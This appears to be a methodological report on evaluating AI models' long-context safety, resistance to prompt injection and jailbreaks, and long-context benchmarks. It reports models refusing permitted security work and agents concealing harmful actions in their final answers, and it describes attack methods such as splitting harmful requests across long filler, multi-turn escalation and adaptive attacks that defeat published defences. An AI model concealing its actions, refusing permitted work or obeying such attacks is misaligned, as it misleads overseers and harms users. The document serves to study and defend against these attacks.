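Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests with no filler, within 16,000 tokens of text from books, and within 64,000. In one version the request appeared in full. In three others the researchers divided it, so that one passage might describe an action without its target and another might name the target. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question. With no filler, all 15 models were 100% safe on the requests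 that appeared in full. The table shows results for some of the models in the other conditions, averaged across the three divided versions.

| Model | Full request, 64,000 tokens | Divided request, no filler | Divided request, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 100% | 44% | 60% |
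| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 models | 95% | 55% | 42% |

GPT-oss-120b did better than GPT-5.2 on divided requests without filler but far worse at 64,000 tokens. Dividing the request caused most of the average loss, and length added to it. But length alone made Gemini 3 Flash comply with 45% of the requests that appeared in full.

The researchers also split harmless requests the same way to check whether GPT-oss-20b, a smaller model, could still reassemble them. At 64,000 tokens it still reconstructed 95–100% of them, but its safety rate on the harmful requests had fallen to 40–53%. The safety scoring is also lenient, because an answer counted as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful aim. Muddled attempts to help counted as safe, so part of Qwen's improvement with length may reflect lost ability.

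The best evidence that long-context ability and safety can improve together comes from increasing reasoning effort. At 64,000 tokens, Fu and colleagues raised GPT-oss-120b's safety on divided requests from 12% to 63% by switching from low to high reasoning effort, so a card should state the setting used. In the many-shot results, however, the larger models that learned better from examples were also easier to mislead with them. In the padded agent tests, lost ability sometimes reduced the harm that an agent could do. A good long-context score is therefore poor evidence that a model stays safe at the same length, and a card needs a separate safety measurement.

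### The same safety items at several lengths

That measurement crosses attack with length. The developer runs the same harmful requests with and without an attack, and repeats both at several input lengths. If S is the share of requests that the model handles safely, the extra loss from combining the two is:

extra loss = [S(no attack, long) − S(attack, long)] − [S(no attack, short) − S(attack, short)]

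Suppose a model responds safely to 98% of short plain requests, 94% of short attacks, 96% of long plain requests and 70% of long attacks. Separate tests would show a loss of four points from the attack and two from length, so a reader who added them would expect 92% for long attacks. The actual rate of 70% is 22 points lower.

The developer must use the same requests at every length, as Fu and colleagues did. It should test more than two lengths, including one near the advertised limit, and place the request both before and after the filler. The test should also include matched harmless requests. When Fu and colleagues tested a small model with added safety training, its safety on divided requests rose from 34% to 82%, but it refused 41% of harmless requests on another benchmark, up from 1.6%.

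A company that trains large models can afford such a test. It might use 100 harmful requests, the same 100 under attack, and 100 matching harmless requests, each at 2,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. The inputs would total about 101 million tokens. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, they would cost about $500 with the request placed at one position in the input, excluding output and grading.

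## Measuring resistance to adversarial inputs

An attack success rate depends on the test as much as on the model. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded in 0.56% of attempts when the model was writing code and in 3.70% when it was browsing the web. They succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios. With safeguards on, no browser attacks succeeded. A reader who saw only one of these results might conclude that Opus 5 is almost immune, or that attacks succeed about a third of the time.

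### The attacker's access and goal

A tester first decides what the attacker can write, what they can observe and what they want to achieve. In Anthropic's injection tests, the attacker controls some of the material that an agent reads and wants the agent to take a harmful action. The attacker can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. In both respects the test is harder on the model than ordinary use, because real attackers seldom know their target so well and repeated failures may expose them.

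Attack success also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON, a safeguard that runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. Their automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with that information. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design. A test that withholds it may overstate the defence's resistance to attackers who have read the documentation.

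When the attacker is the user, the tester also has to choose between single messages and conversations. Conley and Chang (2026), of the security vendor Cisco, tested 15 closed models both ways. Cisco sent each model 2,006 single messages and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations. These attacks are jailbreaks, because they use strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation by the user, though SC Media describes them as prompt injections. The table combines SC Media's figures with those for Nova 2 Lite from SiliconANGLE (2026).

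| Model | Success with single messages | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Single-message attacks had the same success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast and Nova 2 Lite, but multi-turn attacks succeeded 11 times as often against Grok as against Nova. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn rate to 43.5%, so a success rate means little unless the model card also gives the reasoning setting.

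The Amazon results are odd because an attacker who has several turns can always open with a single message that works, so no model can be safer against every possible conversation than against single messages. Cisco must therefore have used different attacks in its conversations than in its single messages, which may also explain part of the gap for the other models. The sample is also smaller than the number of attacks suggests, since Cisco averaged about 97 conversations per model, with nearly five attacks in each.

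Cisco recommends a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, which would include eight of the 15 models. A rule based only on the gap would miss a model that failed 60% of the time in both tests. Cisco also concludes that companies need protection outside the model, and it sells such protection. Its comparison is good evidence that single-message tests can rank models in the wrong order, but weaker evidence about how much each extra turn helps an attacker.

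### The choice of surfaces

A model can resist attacks well on one surface and badly on another. When Claude Mythos 5 used extended thinking without added safeguards, attackers succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts and 29.7% of browser attempts. Opus 5 was about as resistant in coding and far more resistant in the browser. The coding results alone would not have helped a deployer choose between the two models for a browser assistant.

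In the public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that call software tools, 3.13% against agents that operate a screen and 2.51% against coding agents. The order varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable when operating a screen, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded. Three of the 13 models can't process images and were not tested in those scenarios, so their overall rates exclude the setting where Gemini did worst.

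Anthropic's figures are less suitable for comparing one surface with another. The coding test used an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario, while the browser test used attacks from professional red-teamers, with ten attempts per scenario. The browser rate for Opus 5 is almost seven times the coding rate, but better attacks may explain some of the difference. Comparing models on the same surface is safer, as long as they all faced the same attacker.

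### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static test is easy to run and repeat, but a developer can train a model on attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker who fails can change the text and try again.

Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. In the automated attacks, a program proposed a batch of texts, tried them on the protected model, scored the results and used the best texts to write the next batch. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

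Two of the defences only change the prompt. One marks the text that the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters failed against 71% of attacks.

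These figures don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. The researchers had ample computing power, chose the attack most likely to work against each defence, and let the attacker see the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider may not have. They also think filters are worth using against unsophisticated attackers. But the results show that a defence can have a near-zero attack success rate on fixed attacks and still fail almost completely against an attacker who adapts, so that rate can't support a claim that a model is secure.

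Developers sometimes call an attacker adaptive when it has adapted to a model other than the one being tested. In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan's attack tool Shade practised on the test scenarios against earlier models, then used what it had learned to attack Opus 5. An attacker trained on Opus 5 might have achieved a success rate above 0.56%. If Opus 4.8 was among the earlier models, the comparison also favours Opus 5, because Shade had already practised on the older model. In the computer-use test, Anthropic let the attacker optimise directly against the test cases.

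#### People and programs as attackers

Nasr and colleagues found that, on a subset of their scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human attackers succeeded in all of them. The human score combines the results of more than 500 participants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, so it doesn't show that one person would do better than the automated search.

Automated attackers have improved since then. OpenAI trained its attacker GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defending models learned at the same time (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI says this took as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a reposted news item, reports success rates of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for human red-teamers, but adds that attacks through images or over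 several turns still need people. These figures are second-hand, so they are weak evidence.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained against GPT-Red, fails one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections. But on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts almost as often against Sol (20.0%) as against GPT-5.5 (20.8%). Training against one kind of attack apparently did little to protect against the other. The second result would matter more to a deployer whose agent reads email from strangers.

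#### Where fixed attacks come from

Gray Swan's benchmark is a static test. The version used for the Opus 5 card had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, chosen because they worked against several models. Opus 5 did best, with an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 16.5% for the best rival, Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards and the rival models through their public endpoints, which may have had safeguards. Those would have helped the rivals, so they can't explain Opus 5's lead.

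Where the attacks come from may matter more. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the others, while none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. A developer could therefore make a strong model look almost perfect by testing it on attacks collected from weak ones. Anthropic warns that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because participants were attacking that model when they wrote the attacks.

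Results also depend heavily on who selects the attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested models in June and July for the research organisation FAR.AI, using jailbreaks assembled from 67 known techniques. They excluded any method that adapts to its target. A program generated 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more from the same techniques. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

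| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 designed by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For Grok 4.5, expert selection raised the share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks from 6% to 77%. Timm and colleagues also estimated that finding one by random search would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such an estimate usefully supplements a success rate because it indicates which attackers could afford to try, although it assumes they have FAR.AI's software. The researchers present the test as a minimum standard. A model that fails it lacks protections that other companies already use, but passing doesn't rule out vulnerability to adaptive attacks.

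#### When a benchmark stops being useful

Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the public competition behind the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Within about a year, Anthropic had stopped reporting that benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases.

A saturated benchmark can't reliably separate a good model from a better one. If a single attack succeeds 0.1% of the time against one model and 0.01% of the time against another, a test of 200 independent attacks has an 82% chance of recording no successes against the first and a 98% chance against the second. A reader will usually see two zeros and miss the tenfold difference in risk.

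Gray Swan repeats its competition with new scenarios to keep the test difficult. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August, and a new three-week contest against agents in the software that customers use. Because the attacks change, a model's score in one round can't be compared with another model's score in the next. To show progress, a developer has to run the old model on the new attacks, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8.

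### The attempt budget

Developers can report an attack's success rate per attempt or per scenario. In the coding test on Opus 5, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of the 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in total. About 45 attempts (0.56%) succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios (33%). The per-attempt rate suits a deployer who fears one hostile email sent to thousands of assistants, while the per-scenario rate is closer to the risk from an attacker who keeps returning to the same target.

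It is tempting to calculate one from the other. If every attempt had the same probability p of success, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success within k attempts would be:

success within k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here (1 − p) is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k fail. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. Over 15 attempts, the formula gives:

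1 − 0.969^15 = 1 − 0.62 = 38%

The reported figure is 20.0%, about half as much, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose attacks succeed 14% of the time in 22% of the scenarios and never succeed in the rest. The average attempt still succeeds 3.1% of the time (0.22 × 14%), but over 15 attempts:

0.22 × (1 − 0.86^15) = 0.22 × 0.90 = 20%

In this example, most of the later attempts are wasted on scenarios that can't be broken or that the attacker has already broken. Even 1,000 attempts would bring the total to only 22%, whereas the simple formula predicts almost certain success. Real scenarios don't divide so neatly, but any variation in difficulty lowers the result in the same way. Similarity between attacks also lowers it, since a model that resists one text will probably resist a near copy.

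The same pattern appears on every surface in the Opus 5 card. The last column below gives the number of scenarios attackers would have broken if all scenarios had been equally difficult. The tests used extended thinking and no added safeguards.

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if equally difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
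| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successful attacks came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. The average across all scenarios was 0.54%, which greatly understates the risk for a deployer whose product resembles that scenario. A short description of what failed there would be more useful than a more precise average.

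The formula can also give a figure that is too low, because an adaptive attacker improves over repeated attempts. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against a defence called Data Sentinel, almost all of the attacker's first attempts failed. Midway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. A rate measured over the first few attempts would have understated the attacker's later success.

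Testers have to measure attack success after different numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the one-attempt rate. VentureBeat reported such measurements from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a screen with extended thinking and no safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. A card that reported only the first figure would have shown less than a quarter of the eventual rate. Treating the attempts as independent would have overestimated the rate, predicting 95% after only 15 attempts.

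### Safeguards on or off

In Anthropic's browser test, "auto mode", which combines the scanner with the classifier that blocks dangerous actions, cut the attack success rate from 3.70% to zero. In coding, the scanner alone cut the rate from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4.

Neither browser result applies to every customer. Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs the scanner, so nobody uses it unprotected. Customers who leave auto mode off have the scanner but not the classifier, a combination Anthropic did not include in the test. The unprotected rate is more relevant to a deployer who builds a separate browser agent through the API, if that agent resembles Cowork.

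Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat both layers independently, because one inspects what comes in and the other what goes out. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks will pass both. But an attacker who knows about both safeguards can search for text that passes both, which makes their failures related. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past several filters in combination. Anthropic calls its browser evaluation adaptive but doesn't specify whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks against auto mode, which readers need to know to judge the zero.

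Safeguards are less effective in some settings. When Opus 4.6 was operating a computer screen, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which would still be far too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

### Judging whether an attack succeeded

An attack success rate depends on how testers define success. In most of Gray Swan's scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether its final answer concealed this. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and was judged to have concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 was judged to have concealed only 23.7% of its harmful actions, so its headline rate of 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. A deployer who would lose money whether or not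 the agent admits what it did needs the higher rates, which count all harmful actions.

The attack success rate also depends on the denominator. Competitors made 271,588 attempts but asked for a verdict on only 67,634, usually after seeing how the agent had responded. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the attempts or 12.8% of the verdicts. Dziemian and colleagues used attempts, which better measure an attacker's effort.

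Ordinary software can check whether an agent sent an email or deleted a file. Whether a chatbot's answer gives real help with a harmful request is a matter of judgement, and testers usually leave that judgement to another language model. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses to check their automated judge. It wrongly recorded a success for 2.3% of the responses that people had labelled as failures, and it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If t is the true success rate, the judge will report:

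measured rate = t × (1 − 0.236) + (1 − t) × 0.023

If the true attack success rate is 50%, the measured rate is 39%, so the judge makes a weak model look safer than it is. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 3%, and three-quarters of the recorded successes are false positives. Developers who report very low rates should have people read every recorded success, which is practical because there will be few of them.

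The missed jailbreaks probably also reduced FAR.AI's counts. If the judge's errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 75% of requests would have scored about 58%, below the threshold. To score 75%, it would have had to work on about 98% of requests. The order of the models still holds, since the judge's error rates were similar for the two that failed most often, but there may have been more universal jailbreaks than the researchers recorded.

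Automated attackers can exploit a judge's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues trained one attacker to make a model print a certain phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own text, which raised its score but revealed little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to measure how often the model and its safeguards obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, its coding agent, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Each request ran ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the malicious requests than Opus 5 (92.37% compared with 89.00%), but it failed on 8.45% of the permitted ones, compared with 0.18% for Opus. Opus is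 therefore the better choice for a company that does security testing.

Injection tests need a similar control. The tester can run the same tasks with the safeguards on but no attack, and record how many the agent completes. Anthropic's table of browser results has no column for harmless actions that auto mode blocked, so a deployer can't tell how much legitimate work was lost in getting to zero successful attacks.

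Most filters can be made stricter or more lenient, and the setting affects both missed attacks and false alarms. Nasr and colleagues noted that many of their successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, which a filter could hardly catch without flagging many genuine notes. A tester should therefore measure attacks and harmless material at the same setting, preferably the one customers will use. Otherwise a developer could report the attack success rate from a strict setting and the false alarm rate from a lenient one.

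### Uncertainty and the meaning of zero

Forty scenarios are a small sample. If they were drawn at random from similar coding tasks, 13 broken scenarios would give a 95% interval of about 20% to 48% for the true share attackers can break. Without extended thinking, attackers broke 8 scenarios, which gives an interval of about 10% to 35%. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. For Mythos 5, attackers broke 8 coding scenarios without the scanner and 11 with it. A scanner seems unlikely to help an attacker, so differences of this size are probably noise.

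Counting attempts instead of scenarios can make a result look more certain than it is. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate of attacks on agents that call tools. That narrow range seems to treat each attempt as independent evidence, but the attempts came from only 18 scenarios, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A better method is to resample whole scenarios. The tester draws 18 scenarios at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the success rate. The tester repeats this process several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

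A result of zero needs an interval too. The limit of about 2.3% for Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios is the value of p, the probability that a scenario can be broken, at which the chance of seeing no break at all falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^129 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) = 2.3%

The limit should be calculated from the 129 scenarios. Using the 1,290 attempts would give a limit of 0.23%, which is too low because ten attempts on the same web page are not ten independent tests. With 14 scenarios and no successes, the true share could still be up to 19%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 scenarios with no successes.

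Even a low upper limit on the rate of successful attacks can leave many undiscovered. None of the 1,000 random combinations FAR.AI tested was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the upper limit is about 0.3% of all such combinations. But Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million valid combinations, so a rate of 0.3% would mean more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

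The limit a test places on the attack success rate applies only to attacks like those tested, however large the sample. Even if a commissioned test finds no successful attacks, a researcher may later break the same product with an attack designed for it.

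## Measuring performance at different input lengths

A tester can find out how much of an advertised context window is usable by giving the model comparable tasks at several input lengths and looking for the point where its scores fall too far. That point depends heavily on the task. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, kept 89% of its score on a question-answering task when inputs grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens (from 86.4% to 77.0%). On NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares almost no words with the passage that answers it, the model kept only 47% of its score (from 36.7% to 17.2%).

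### One planted fact

The best-known design is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks the model about it. For example, the tester might put "The caretaker keeps the spare key in the blue teapot" into a collection of essays on trade policy, then ask where the spare key is. Repeating this at different lengths and positions shows where simple lookup starts to fail. *VTCBench* (2025) calls the test useful for checking basic context window functionality but too weak to measure understanding.

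A perfect score shows little more than that the model can look up a sentence. The words "spare key" appear in both the question and the needle, so the model can find the sentence by matching words. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the sentence is also easier to find because it has nothing to do with the essays around it. And the model needs only that one sentence to answer, whereas a question about a contract may depend on a definition, an exception and a later amendment. A low score is more informative, because a model that can't find the teapot at 500,000 tokens will probably struggle with anything harder at that length.

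### RULER and NoLiMa

*RULER* (2024) added harder synthetic tasks in four categories: retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering. In a tracing item, the text might state that A is 7, that B equals A and, thousands of tokens later, that C equals B. The model must list every letter that stands for 7. An aggregation item might ask for the most frequent words in a long list. Each task isolates one operation, so a tester can see whether a model fails at following links or at counting. Of 17 models tested at 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, almost all scored perfectly at finding the planted fact but got worse on other tasks as inputs grew. Some copied text from the input or answered from memory instead of using the input.

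Yen and colleagues point out that developers still rely heavily on recall tests, such as RULER and tests that ask a model to find a planted fact. But by 2026 the leading models had saturated RULER's aggregation tasks, so a high score on those tasks no longer distinguishes between them.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the words shared by the question and the needle, which make the needle easy to find. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make that connection while searching, because no word in the question leads to the needle.

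NoLiMa therefore isolates search by meaning, though it also requires general knowledge. A model that never learned where the opera house stands will fail at any length, so the drop from the short-input score is more informative than the score itself. A high score doesn't show that the model can combine several passages or identify the sentence it relied on. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the test so that the model must also cite the needle. Some items include a second needle that contradicts general knowledge. For instance, a sentence placing the opera house in Leipzig would help a tester see whether the model relies on the text or on what it learned in training.

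### MRCR and GraphWalks

OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can find one item among near copies. In a long conversation, the user might ask for a poem about otters eight times, with other requests in between, and then ask the model to reproduce the fourth poem. All eight poems match the description, so the model can identify the right one only by its order. A deployer whose files contain eight drafts of the same letter has a similar problem. But MRCR only requires the model to copy the poem, so a high score doesn't show that the model can reason about what it finds.

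Two MRCR scores may not be comparable even at the same input length. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the mean match ratio, which gives partial credit to a reply that resembles the right text. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of long-context tests, counted only exact matches. A reply with one wrong word could get almost full marks under Anthropic's rule and none under the rule in *ATLAS*.

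GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, fills the input with a list of arrows between points named by random codes. A tiny version might be:

A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, D→E

One type of question asks for every point exactly two steps from A, which is D. The other asks for the "parents" of a point, meaning those with an arrow to it, so the parents of D are B and C. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall R (the share of the right answers that it gives):

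F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose there are four correct answers and the model lists five, three of which are correct. Then precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

GraphWalks tests only repeated lookup, where each step depends on the one before and the model can't use meaning to guess the answer. With 64,000 tokens for reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored 71.1% on finding parents and 41.2% on counting steps. For both tasks, half the problems had about 256,000 tokens and half had about a million. Finding parents takes one search through the list, while each further step needs a new search from the points just found. A high score doesn't show that a model can follow cross-references in a contract, where one clause may describe another without naming it.

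Anthropic corrected three problems in this artificial test. The suggested scoring gave zero to a model that correctly answered "no points". The original question didn't make clear whether points at smaller distances counted. In addition, 24 answer keys wrongly included the starting point, though only for problems shorter than the ones Anthropic reported results for. Anyone who runs the original version may get different scores from the same model.

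### Realistic documents and code

A tester can instead use material that people work with. In LongCodeBench, the model receives a software repository and either answers a multiple-choice question about how the code works or makes a requested change, which the tester checks by running the code. LongBench-v2 has 503 four-choice questions about reports, dialogues, repositories and other material of 8,000 to 2 million words. *One Thousand and One Pairs* uses pairs of nearly identical statements about a book, one true and one false, written by people who have read it. Judging whether a statement is true may require knowledge of the whole plot.

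These tests come closer to practical use, but they don't isolate any single ability. A model that answers a question about a repository incorrectly may have missed the relevant file, misunderstood the programming language or lost track of a variable. It may also answer correctly by remembering the repository from its training data or by guessing, which alone gets 25% on four-choice questions. A tester also can't make a repository longer without changing the task. Huang and colleagues therefore run LongBench-v2 only at its original lengths and leave it out of their measurements of decline.

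### Holding everything but length constant

A lower score on longer inputs is evidence that length hurts performance only if the questions are equally hard at every length. *Sequential-NIAH* (2025), which asks models to extract several planted facts in order, found that accuracy fell for most models as texts got longer and for all models as the number of facts increased. A test of length therefore has to plant the same number of facts at every length.

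Using the same questions at every length also makes the result more precise. Suppose a model answers 92 of 100 questions correctly at 8,000 tokens and 84 of 100 at 128,000. If the two sets contain different questions, the 95% interval for the drop is about −1 to 17 percentage points, so there may be no drop. If they contain the same questions, and at 128,000 tokens the model misses nine it had answered correctly at 8,000 and correctly answers one it had missed, the interval is about 2 to 14 points.

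The filler has to stay similar too. *UNREAL* (2026) compared two kinds of distractor on NoLiMa, with the needed passage always present. Passages retrieved for the question by a search tool hurt performance more than the same number of random passages, and the difference grew as the researchers added more passages. A test with random filler would therefore overestimate performance for a product that puts search results in the input.

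Tests should vary where the needed passage appears in the input, because its position affects many models' performance. If the passage always comes last, a long-input test may measure little more than how the model handles recent text. A tester can place each passage near the start, in the middle and near the end, then report the score for the worst position along with the average.

Length slices should be narrow enough for their scores to be useful to a deployer. The longest MRCR slice in Anthropic's card runs from about 524,000 to 1,024,000 tokens. One average for that range can't show whether a model is still reliable at 600,000 tokens. Testing at fixed lengths avoids this problem but leaves the lengths in between untested.

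Model cards that give input lengths in tokens should also name the tokenizer. Yen and colleagues counted tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer, and their 512,000-token inputs often came to more than 600,000 tokens for commercial models. Because of such differences, some MRCR problems in the million-token slice and half of the GraphWalks problems exceeded the limit of Anthropic's API. Anthropic ran them with an internal setting, so customers can't reproduce those scores. Its MRCR score on just the problems that fit was within one point of its score on the full set. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* avoids the issue by setting lengths in characters, from 10,000 to a million.

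If an input exceeds the context window, the tester has to decide how to shorten or split it. Huang and colleagues cut text from the middle, which may remove the passage the question is about. The score then reflects what a customer with the same software would get, but it no longer measures how well the model uses the text it receives.

The reasoning budget, the number of tokens a model may use to reason before it answers, can raise or lower its score. In the longest MRCR slice, Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% with 64,000 tokens for reasoning and 76.0% at its maximum effort setting. In the slice from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, it scored slightly higher at maximum effort (93.0%) than with 64,000 tokens for reasoning (91.9%). Reasoning also takes up space in the context window. Yen and colleagues prepared inputs of a million tokens but did not test models on them because they wanted to leave room for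 reasoning.

Giving every model the same budget makes the comparison cleaner, while using the setting each developer recommends comes closer to what customers will use. Huang and colleagues used the recommended settings but tested Qwen3.5-397B both with and without reasoning. On their combined measure up to 128,000 tokens, it scored 71.0 with reasoning and 63.1 without, a larger gap than the one between many neighbouring models in their ranking.

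### Padded inputs and natural lengths

Most of these controls require padding, which means adding filler to a short problem. Padding lets the tester keep the question and vary only the length, but a law firm would not submit a contract surrounded by essays. The alternative is to use documents at their natural length. These are realistic, but long documents differ from short ones in many ways besides length.

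In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 reading questions without cutting or padding any text. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much its words overlapped with the reference answer. The average score was 0.556 when the input filled 40% of the model's 128,000-token window and 0.302 when it filled 50%. They concluded that performance collapses at about 43% of the window and advised users to stay below 40%.

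The evidence for this threshold is weak. All the short items came from SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopaedia passages, and all the long ones from NarrativeQA, which asks about whole stories, so comparing short and long inputs also means comparing two kinds of question. The change of dataset alone can't explain the drop between 40% and 50%, because all the items in that range came from NarrativeQA, but the longer stories may also have had harder questions. The stated lengths are also inconsistent. The researchers place the SQuAD items at 5% to 10% of the window, which would be at least 6,500 tokens, but give their average length as 700 characters, or fewer than 200 tokens.

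Wang and colleagues used five methods to find the threshold, but the close agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. Four searched for a peak only between 30% and 60% of the window and the fifth only between 35% and 55%, so none could have put the threshold at 20% or 80%. The researchers also discarded every score of exactly 0 or 1 before searching. Their scoring rule gives exactly 1 to any answer that contains the reference phrase, so this removed many clearly correct answers along with the clearly wrong ones.

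A better natural-length test would take all its items from one source and run each question with both the full document and a short extract, as Chroma did with chat histories. This takes more work because someone has to mark the passages needed to answer each question. Padding is easier for a developer who wants one clean measurement of the effect of length, but a deployer who already has a few hundred real documents with checked answers can learn more from those.

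### Degradation curves

Huang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Meituan, argue in *ATLAS* (May 2026) that developers should report a curve of scores against input length instead of one score. Their benchmark has 6,438 items covering eight abilities, including retrieval, reasoning, code and memory of long conversations. It tests seven of these at up to eight lengths, doubling from 8,000 to a million tokens. The paper reports results for 26 models.

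To summarise a curve, they use the area under it. For each pair of neighbouring lengths, they average the two scores and weight the result by the distance between the lengths:

area score = sum of [(L₂ − L₁) × (S₁ + S₂) / 2] / (longest length − shortest length)

Here L₁ and L₂ are neighbouring lengths, and S₁ and S₂ are the scores at those lengths. Because the lengths keep doubling, the scores at 512,000 and a million tokens together receive 63% of the weight, while the score at 8,000 tokens receives 0.4%. The researchers intended the longest inputs to count most, and two other weightings changed no model's rank by more than one place. Still, a deployer whose inputs rarely exceed 20,000 tokens should read the curve and ignore the summary score.

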